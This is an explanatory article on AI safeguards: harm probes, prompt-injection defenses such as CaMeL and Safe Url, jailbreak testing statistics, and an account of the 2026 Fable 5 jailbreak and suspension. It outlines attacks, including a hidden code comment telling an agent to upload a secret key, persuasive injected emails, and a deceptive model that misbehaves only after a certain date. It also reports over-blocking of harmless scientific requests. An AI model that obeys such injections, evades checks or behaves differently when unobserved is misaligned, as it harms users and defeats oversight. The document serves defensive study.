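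Defenders of the method replied that refusing oddly worded requests does little damage. That is fair for someone who asks how to install software without committing a crime, but hardly for the Covid patient. They also pointed out that the model refused harmful requests that contained no alarming words, and harmful requests in French, which is good evidence that it doesn't merely react to such words. But a model that refuses more of everything also refuses more attacks, so some of the drop from 38.1% to 3.8% may come from a stricter standard for which requests are acceptable, and the original comparison can't show how much.

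### Reading representations with a probe

A probe reads a model's representations without changing the model. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same examples as their circuit breakers and set them to refuse about as many ordinary requests as the circuit breakers did. Across five of the tests, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded an average of 9.0% of the time with the simplest probe, 6.8% with a slightly larger one and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attacks were not designed to evade the probes, so the true gap may be wider.

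Probes still have practical advantages. A developer can retrain one without changing the model, choose its threshold, and pass doubtful cases to a better classifier. Anthropic's latest safeguard uses a probe this way as its first stage.

#### The formula

For each token, the probe multiplies every number in the representation *r* by a learned weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant *b*:

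*z* = *w* · *r* + *b*

The score *z* is then converted to a probability of harm, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), so a score of 0 gives 50% and −2 gives about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues gave their probe the representations from every layer at once, and it performed worse with fewer layers.

#### Averaging over 16 tokens

A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer. In training, Anthropic therefore averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

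*s*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅)/16

Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8. The score of 8 alone corresponds to a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score of −1.375 corresponds to only 20%. A probe trained this way therefore needs fairly steady evidence to raise an alarm. In use, the system replaces this average with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so that it stores one number instead of 16.

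#### A loss that ignores the harmless opening

The training examples have one label for the whole exchange. But a harmful answer often opens with a harmless paragraph, and a harmless answer may open with the same one. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe toward 50% on that paragraph, which is wrong in both cases. Anthropic's earlier output classifier had a similar difficulty, and its developers dealt with it by gradually shifting the training target. For the probe, they weight each position by its own score:

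*w*ₜ = exp(*s*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*s*/τ)

The sum covers all positions, and τ, which controls how strongly the weights favor high scores, is 1. If an answer has three positions, with scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets 98.7% of the weight. In a harmful answer, low scores on the opening therefore add very little to the loss, as long as the probe gives a high score to the harm later. In a harmless answer with the same scores, nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm, so training corrects it strongly. This weighting suits a system in which one alarm ends the answer.

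### Cheap checks that make different mistakes

A probe adds almost no computation because it reads representations that the protected model already computes. In Cunningham's example, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers per layer, and the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

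The team tested its probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had not been used in training. With each classifier's threshold set to allow refusals in 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of the attacks. That was nearly as good as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did, so relying on it alone would affect chemists and biologists most.

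Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and the Haiku classifier make fewer of the same mistakes. When the team ranked the attacks by how suspicious each classifier rated them, the two separate classifiers' rankings were more alike than those of the Haiku classifier and the probe, although all had been trained on similar examples. Separate classifiers interpret the text themselves and may misread a disguise in the same way. The probe uses the interpretation of the model writing the answer, which presumably has to understand the disguise to help the attacker.

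In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This arrangement uses 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's old separate classifiers and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours. The evidence for the reduction in compute is much stronger than the evidence for any gain in robustness.

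### Probes in Gemini

Google has also put probes into the public versions of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which concerned requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's probes read the model's representations of the request and any earlier conversation, but not of the answer, so they are in effect input filters.

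The main difficulty was prompt length. A Gemini prompt can run to about a million tokens, and a simple probe averages its scores over all of them. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 200 belong to a harmful request and score 10 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.998, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

The team's chosen design looks at windows of ten tokens instead. Within each window it takes a weighted average, with learned weights *a* for how much each token's score *v* should count:

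window score = Σ *a* *v* / Σ *a*

The probe's result depends only on the highest window score, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute it. The table compares this probe with two simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to judge the requests.

| | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks disguised by another AI model missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
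|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, average over everything | 14% | 99% | 48% | 11% | 0.5% |
| Simple probe, highest running average | 11% | 2% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| Chosen probe | 9% | 3% | 42% | 7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 21% | 14% | 0.7% |

The running average in the second row catches most attacks but flags about one harmless long prompt in seven, too many for a company to accept. Google trained its chosen probe only on short prompts, and it still handled long ones well. Training a standard design on long prompts gave similar results but was 22 times as expensive.

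The chosen probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Flash did, partly because Kramár and colleagues set its threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. But they also accept that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs found some that performed about as well overall, but it did not solve that problem.

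As at Anthropic, the probe works best when paired with a second model. It accepts requests with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. The pair cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request. It made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, though the difference is within the margin of error.

### Whether a harmful representation describes an outcome

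The evidence suggests that probes and circuit breakers give developers something weaker than an outcome model that no change of wording could defeat. They would provide such a model if harm had a single internal pattern and they found it.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new prompts from the collections used in training, but they recognized only between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other collections of harmful prompts. A method that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on new prompts from the training collections, so a high score there doesn't require any grasp of meaning.

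The team then replaced the harmful content in the prompts with harmless content but kept their form, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When the team reworded the same prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had apparently learned what a typical request in a collection of harmful prompts looks like, which makes them closer to an adversary model than to an outcome model.

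This may be due more to the examples than to the representations. The harmful prompts came from safety tests, while the harmless ones were general instructions or factual questions. The two groups therefore differed in form as well as meaning, and nothing in training favored a probe that relied on meaning. Google's training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and its chosen probe flagged only 7% of such questions in testing. Anthropic's training data also pairs restricted subjects with permitted ones. A probe trained on such contrasts can't do well just by recognizing a style of question.

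Even with better examples, the definition remains incomplete. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful examples into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Every model resisted attacks well in its own category, but its resistance in other categories depended on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. Training on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities generalized better than training on cybercrime. If all harms shared one representation, training on any of the six categories should have worked nearly as well as training on the others.

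A "harmful representation" is therefore an outcome model that consists of examples. It works against many new attacks because different wordings of a familiar harm often lead to similar representations, but it does little against a harm that resembles nothing in the training set. It also reflects the judgment of whoever labeled the examples. A larger text classifier that had learned from Anthropic's written rules produced the labels for the company's probe, so a gap in those rules probably carries over to the probe. A reviewer can notice that chlorine is missing by reading the rules, but not by looking at the probe's weights.

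Even a perfect probe wouldn't do what Hubinger wanted, because it can react only to the current input and can't predict what the model would do if given the factors of RSA-2048. Circuit breakers come closer in principle. If a hidden trigger made a model start writing something harmful, they might interrupt it even if no one knew about the trigger, but Zou and colleagues tested them against jailbreaks, not triggers of this kind.

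The model computes its internal representations only from its input, so they cannot distinguish a security tester from a burglar who sends the same words.

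## Limiting what an AI agent can do

An agent's harmful act is usually a command to other software. To pay someone, for example, a banking agent has to call a payment tool with an account number and an amount. A short program can block every payment above $50, or every payment to an unfamiliar account, without interpreting the text that led to the payment. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, a person or a classifier has to judge how dangerous the text is.

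An agent's attackers are harder to describe than the outcomes it must be kept from causing, because they can be anyone whose text the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 chats. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), attacks worked on all 13 models, between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time. The difference between modeling the adversary and modeling the outcome is therefore greater for agents than for chatbots.

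### Spotting a lie or limiting its effect

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues for limiting what a deceived agent can do. Early injections were often blunt commands, but the most effective ones now resemble con artists' stories. One email from 2025 looked like ordinary correspondence about a company restructuring, and it worked half the time in tests. Filtering out such an email would require knowing whether the meeting it mentions took place and whether the sender has any authority. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

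Companies already face this problem with their staff. A customer service worker who can give refunds will sometimes believe a false story, so the company's software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a human in the agent's position, then building the same ones for the agent.

Tests of injection detectors support the argument. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker six rounds to improve each injection, telling it only how often each version worked. One detector had stopped every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same detector, only 4.6% succeeded, so the model's own resistance matters too.

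OpenAI still treats recognizing attacks as useful. It reports that most known attempts to steal information from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model has been trained to refuse. The limits on what an agent can do are for the attempts that get past this training.

### Sources and sinks

Source-sink analysis traces how an attack could reach something valuable. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or following a link. An attack needs both, so designers can stop it by blocking either one. They have to work out who can write to each source, which is a small adversary model, but they don't have to predict what those people will write.

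The UT Austin teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* apply this to an agent that reviews a stranger's code. The code has a comment containing a hidden instruction to upload the programmer's secret login key, and the slides compare four safeguards.

| Safeguard | Effect on the theft |
|---|---|
| Saved copy of the project | None, because restoring files doesn't take back a key |
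| Approval prompt | Stops it if the programmer reads the command |
| No access to files outside the project | The agent can't read the key |
| No connection to unapproved websites | The agent can't send the key |

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data. An agent that reviews code has to read untrusted content, so its designers have to remove one of the other two.

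#### The Safe Url check

A link is a less obvious sink, because a web address can carry data and the site that receives the request can record the whole address. If an injection causes an agent to load an address that contains the user's private information, the attacker can read that information in the site's records. The user may see nothing, because the agent can load an image or a link preview in the background.

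OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check called Safe Url, which looks up a link's address in an index of public web addresses. A separate program builds the index without access to anyone's conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. OpenAI chose this approach over a list of trusted websites because some trusted sites forward visitors to other sites, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would stop reading them.

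When the agent tries to load a page, the system looks for the exact address in the index. If the address is there, the agent can load the page automatically. If not, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and asks for approval.

This check contains no description of an attack, so a new style of injection doesn't weaken it. It also interrupts some harmless requests. OpenAI gives the example of a car search link that reveals the user lives in London. The user may be happy to share that, but the system can't detect whether they are.

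The guarantee is also narrow. It covers only data that the agent quietly leaks through a URL, and it doesn't make the page trustworthy. It also applies only where developers have installed it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI added an early version in December 2023. The author later found ways around it and found that parts of the company's macOS and iOS apps lacked it.

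### CaMeL and one email

Safe Url guards a single sink, while CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, controls a whole task. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, and send the reminder there.
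2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan line by line. It fetches the email and labels the text with where it came from and who may read it.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. This model can't use any tools. The interpreter gives the address a label that shows it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the sending tool. If the address is one the user already trusts, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

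Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox. The quarantined model may try to follow it but has no way to forward anything. The privileged model never reads the instruction, so its plan has no forwarding step.

If the email gives a false address for Bob, the plan stays the same, but the reminder would go to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in the two-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023. Their labels fix it because the interpreter can detect that the address came from an untrusted email.

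The label for permitted readers also lets a policy block the agent from sending a document restricted to company staff to an outsider, even one the user knows well.

CaMeL doesn't need to recognize an injection, so rewording one gains the attacker little. But it still makes assumptions about the adversary, because it trusts the user's request and the output of some tools. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that a user may be tricked into pasting in a malicious prompt, which CaMeL would not label as untrusted.

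### What the protection costs

Researchers often test these defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office, banking, Slack and travel settings. *Kairos* (2026) compares several defenses on it. The results below are for one of the three models tested.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 87.0% |
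| Marking untrusted text for the model | 30.8% | 83.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 14.4% | 86.3% |
| Progent, which limits the agent's permitted tool calls | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| CaMeL, with its policies on | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| Kairos, the team's own system | 1.3% | 84.6% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did with no defense. Ma and colleagues likewise found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defenses overall, but that it interfered most with ordinary work on four of five models. Tallam and Miller cite a much higher completion rate of 67% for the original system, so the reduction in completed tasks varies with the models, tasks and policies.

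In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the effect of the policies from the effect of the two-model design. They ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models.

| | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 67% and 71% | 37.5% with both models |
| Attacks stopped, in runs that finished | 617 of 622 | 588 of 588 |

The policies stopped a handful of extra attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. These figures probably understate the policies' value, because in about two-thirds of the benchmark's pairings of task and attack, the attack needs an action that the user's task would never include. The plan alone defeats those attacks. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the remaining third, where the plan already includes the kind of action the attack needs.

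Many of the lost tasks require what the policies forbid. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, the account number has to come from the file, which an outsider may have written. Garby's team built an agent that can approve such a transfer of data while planning, before it reads anything untrusted. It completed 65% to 75% of ordinary tasks across three models, and attacks succeeded in 2 of the 1,296 runs that were attacked.

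Stronger models reduce another part of the performance loss, because the planner needs programming skill to write code that handles information it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on a set of professional tasks with the policies turned off. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. However, better planning can't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

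CaMeL is also slower and more expensive. Tallam and Miller estimate that it roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that checking ten emails could add more than ten seconds. They suggest storing plans for common requests and using ordinary programs instead of a model to read data in a fixed format.

### Extending CaMeL to other agents

Many companies divide work among several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't secure the group. An agent that delegates a task to another can include text from an untrusted source, which the second agent then treats as its user's instructions.

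Their extension sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies, and never with the extension. Zero successes in 949 attacks per model is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test may be too easy for the best models.

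CaMeL's policies check each action as it happens, which is awkward for rules about a whole sequence of actions. For example, a security team might allow an agent to disconnect a computer only after someone approves. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks such rules before the agent acts. It converts the agent's plan into a diagram of every path the plan could take and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. It simplifies loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

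Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to limit. A click at a given point might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen, so a policy can't specify the forbidden action exactly. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes branches in advance for what the screen might show. These plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The system keeps at most 57% of leading models' performance. An attacker can't add branches but can still mislead the agent into taking the wrong one.

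Other systems move the final decision out of the agent. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lets the agent propose an action, which a separate program approves or rejects. The approval applies only to that exact request, so if the recipient changes afterward, the program that would carry out the action refuses. On AgentDojo, this reduced successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, but also reduced completed tasks from 70% to 61%. Developers also limit actions in protocols for models that may themselves work against their operators.

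### Training Atlas against an automated attacker

OpenAI also models the adversary directly. Its Atlas browser has an agent that can click and type on websites much as the user can. Restricting the agent to a short list of actions would make it much less useful, so OpenAI relies partly on training it to ignore prompt injections.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the agent's likely reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before making a final attempt. OpenAI has a head start in finding attacks because outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning.

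OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on each successful attack and also uses the attacks to improve its monitors and other safeguards. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI gave all Atlas users a new version trained on the attacks it had found.

This approach can start earlier than rapid response for input filters, which starts when someone notices a successful attack, because OpenAI looks for new attacks itself. It found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. But the announcement doesn't include attack success rates from before and after the retraining, so it isn't clear how much safer the agent became. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

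The method also depends on an outcome model, because someone has to choose which harms, such as an unwanted email or bank transfer, earn the attacker a reward. If nobody includes the deletion of shared files, the attacker gets no reward for finding injections that cause it.

Another kind of training builds the source labels into the model. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) label every token as coming from the developer, the user, the model or an outside source. They change the model so that outside text has less influence on what it does, and report that almost none of the injection attacks in four collections succeeded. This is a weaker guarantee than removing a tool, because the model still has to learn from examples what the labels mean.

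### The value of a refund limit

Suppose fraudsters submit 10,000 false refund claims to a shop's AI agent. If 2% succeed and each costs the shop $400, it loses $80,000. The shop could train the agent to recognize more false claims, or stop it from paying more than $50 per claim and have staff decide whether to pay the rest. The table assumes that staff reject the rest of each false claim.

| Safeguard | Successful frauds | Loss per fraud | Total loss | Saving |
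|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $400 | $80,000 | |
| Training that halves the success rate | 100 | $400 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| A $50 cap | 200 | $50 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Both | 100 | $50 | $5,000 | $75,000 |

The training would have to stop 87.5% of the successful frauds to save as much as the cap does. The cap also helps more when attackers improve. If someone finds a story that works 20% of the time, the loss rises to $800,000 without a cap and $100,000 with one.

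That $100,000 is still a large loss, because a cap on each claim doesn't limit the number of claims. The shop would also need a limit per customer, and perhaps a daily total above which the agent stops paying until someone investigates.

The cap also makes honest customers wait for staff if they are owed more than $50. If each review costs the shop $5, the cap's $30,000 advantage over the training disappears at 6,000 reviews. A furniture shop might reach that number quickly, but a shop that sells paperbacks probably wouldn't.

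### Harm within the permitted actions

An agent can do damage with an action it has permission to take. In both successful attacks on Garby's agent, the user asked it to pay as a file instructed, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent used the tool and the type of payment that the user had requested. *Bounded Agents* classifies 14 of its remaining failures (78%) as attacks that used the same kind of action as the real task.

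Vague requests make an AI agent easier to attack. Ma and colleagues separated tasks in which the user specifies the action from tasks in which outside text decides it, as when the user says "do everything on my to-do list". Against an unprotected agent using GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the action open, and 64% of the time or less otherwise.

Three of the defenses that limit actions kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of task. Two of them did so partly because they often gave the agent only tools for reading when the request was vague. This prevents the attack but also stops the agent from doing much of the to-do list.

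### Writing the rules and reading the warnings

Someone also has to write a policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller warn that a large organization may have hundreds of tools, with policies that duplicate or contradict each other. A missing rule leaves a specification gap, and errors in the enforcement program have a similar effect. Garby and colleagues found ways for private information to escape CaMeL's labels and built their own system on rules that a computer had proved sound.

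Designers often handle doubtful cases by asking the user. This works badly if the questions come too often, because people start approving requests without reading them. Even experts make such mistakes. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. An approval prompt also requires the user to decide whether a plausible request is honest, which OpenAI considers hard for a filter to do.

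Approval prompts are more useful when they are rare and show the exact action. The UT Austin slides recommend letting an agent edit project files freely, since the programmer can undo the changes, but always asking the programmer before it publishes anything. Tallam and Miller propose a similar scale, from a basic check for reading public data to several forms of approval for wire transfers.

### Harm with no attacker

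Because this method starts with losses, its limits on actions also cover accidents. The UT Austin slides list both accidents and attackers as sources of bad influence, since an outdated file can mislead an agent as easily as a malicious one. The earlier hazard analysis showed that a refund cap limits losses whatever the cause, but training against injections would probably not help an agent that misread an order.

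But the limit has to match the harm. When the calendar agent told a user's colleagues about a private medical appointment, it emailed people the user trusted, so a rule restricting email to unknown recipients would have allowed it. A label that let only the user read the appointment could have stopped the email, but only if someone had decided beforehand that calendar entries can be private.

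## Testing a safeguard and grading the bypasses that are found

Testers can't try every attack on a safeguard or every kind of harm, so they try some and infer how the safeguard would handle the rest. The inference is weak when the test resembles the examples the designers worked from. A detector trained on a famous jailbreak script will recognize that script in a test, but testers learn little from this about how it will handle a new one.

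### Leaving out attacks and leaving out harms

To see how well a safeguard handles novel attacks, testers can withhold a whole family of attacks from its training and then test it on that family. Withholding random examples isn't enough, as Fomin's tests on left-out datasets showed. Testers also need to test an outcome model on kinds of harm withheld from its training. For example, they can check whether a classifier trained on ransomware and spyware recognizes sabotage of a power plant.

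Both tests fit into one grid. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) evaluated Claude Fable 5 and a less capable Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, which gives 40 combinations of attack and harm. The study tested finished models, but a developer could use the same grid while building a classifier, training it on three of the attack families and nine of the harm categories.

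| | Harm category in training | Harm category left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack family in training** | 27 combinations, which test whether it learned its examples | 3 combinations, which test the outcome model |
| **Attack family left out** | 9 combinations, which test the adversary model | 1 combination, which tests both |

Suppose the classifier misses 2% of the attacks in the top left cell, 5% in the bottom left, 60% in the top right and 65% in the bottom right. If every combination has the same number of requests, the average miss rate is 8.6%. This classifier has learned a list of harms and recognizes little outside it, even though its average looks tolerable. A developer who held out only attacks would be satisfied with the 5% miss rate and wouldn't find this weakness.

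Testing on a held-out category measures how well the classifier generalizes, but it can't show whether the written definition is complete, because someone had already listed all ten categories. To find a specification gap, the developer needs people who had no part in writing the definition, such as fraud investigators or hospital staff, to suggest harms it might not cover.

The test also needs harmless requests on the subjects it leaves out, because a classifier that blocks everything would pass every part of the grid. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

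### Why a fixed test flatters a safeguard

Even a carefully divided test becomes easier over time, as developers train on the published attacks and attackers drop techniques that no longer work. A fixed list of harms also becomes outdated, because it includes only what worried its writers at the time. If people also use that list to define the harm, the definition will omit the same things as the test.

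Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Keeping the items private does not add the cases that the test writers missed.

The other remedy is to test with adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that such attacks got past most of twelve published defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the twelve had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. They argue that testers should assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, as cryptographers do, because the aim is to find out whether a defense works at all.

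A company deciding whether to release a model also wants to know how much an attack costs. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by the price of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cited a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this evidence did not come from a rival. Withstanding the leaderboard's attacks shows only that one team with one budget failed to break the model.

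Success rates also need careful interpretation, because an attacker can try more than once. Gray Swan measures the chance of a break within a single attempt. In November 2026 tests involving help with chemical weapons, this was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after about 12 attempts against Gemini 4 Neon and 50 against GPT-6.2 Astra.

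Adaptive testing does little to find forbidden outcomes that an outcome model omits, because testers, such as OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas, usually look only for outcomes that somebody has already listed.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a safeguard gets through *n* test requests without a failure. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses a simple model to work out what this implies for later use. The model assumes that requests are independent, that each has the same unknown chance *p* of causing a failure, and that *p* has a uniform prior, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the test.

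The chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a clean test makes small values of *p* more believable. The updated probability density is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the chance that *m* further uses are also clean, average (1 − *p*)^*m* over this density:

∫₀¹ (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

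| Clean trials | Chance of at least one failure in the next million uses |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 million | 50% |
| 10 million | 9% |
| 100 million | 1% |

A million clean trials therefore leave about even odds of a failure in the next million uses. A service with 10 million exchanges a day would reach a million uses in less than two and a half hours. To bring the chance of a failure down to 1%, the developer needs about 99 clean trials for every later use, which is infeasible for a popular chatbot.

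The uniform prior is rather pessimistic, since it treats a safeguard that almost always fails as just as likely as one that almost never fails. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives extra weight to failure rates near 0 and 1. It lowers the 50% chance to about 29%, so the exact number depends on the prior, but a substantial chance of failure remains after a clean test of this size.

The outlook is much better if a single failure does little damage. After a million trials without a failure, the chance of at least two failures in the next million uses is about 25%. That chance halves for each additional failure, falling to about 1 in 1,000 for ten or more.

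#### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All of this assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, but an attacker chooses requests that don't. Suppose a safeguard fails on one ordinary request in 10 billion. A million random tests have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a request. An attacker who searches for one and finds it can send it repeatedly, and the safeguard will fail every time, even though the tests found no failures.

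The formula is therefore more useful for accidents than for attacks. Customers don't word their complaints to make a refund agent misread an order, so a large sample of past complaints is a fair guide to future ones.

A model might respond to differences between testing and use. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that a deceptive model could look for any such difference, and that the date is easy to find in text from the web. A model that misbehaved only after a certain date could pass any number of tests before then.

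More testing can't remove all doubt about attackers either. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a June 2026 proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but it doesn't show that anyone will find it soon. Developers still need to know how hard the next bypass is to find and how much damage it can do, and both questions became urgent in June 2026.

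### The tests before Fable 5's release

Anthropic and several outside groups tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before its launch. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* summarizes the results.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, without trying to evade the safeguards | Not given | The safeguards blocked every offensive task |
| An unnamed partner | 30 publicly known techniques | None worked |
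| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | None worked |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, on simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | 400 turns | 5.4% success, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8 |
| Trajectory Labs, against an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | Exploited one flaw in the Firefox browser |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, then for some multi-step actions by an agent |

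The safeguards passed the fixed tests in the first two rows perfectly, but those scores predicted little about the results in the later rows. AISI got further in two days than the public did in 1,000 hours, which shows that a tester's skill can matter more than the hours spent. AISI didn't manage to complete a long malicious task from start to finish. It also cautioned that it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new setting, so the hours it needed don't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.

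Based on the 2,000 failed submissions, the clean-test formula gives about even odds that another 2,000 from people of the same ability would include at least one success. It can't estimate the odds for 2,000 submissions from better attackers.

### From the release to the return

Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and security researchers immediately complained about over-blocking. SC Media quotes Anthropic as admitting that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

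Within days, US officials heard that someone had bypassed the safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the bypass to researchers at Amazon and several other companies, who had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and take the model offline. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

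According to CNAS, the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that it had received only "verbal evidence".

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon and trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they considered both extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

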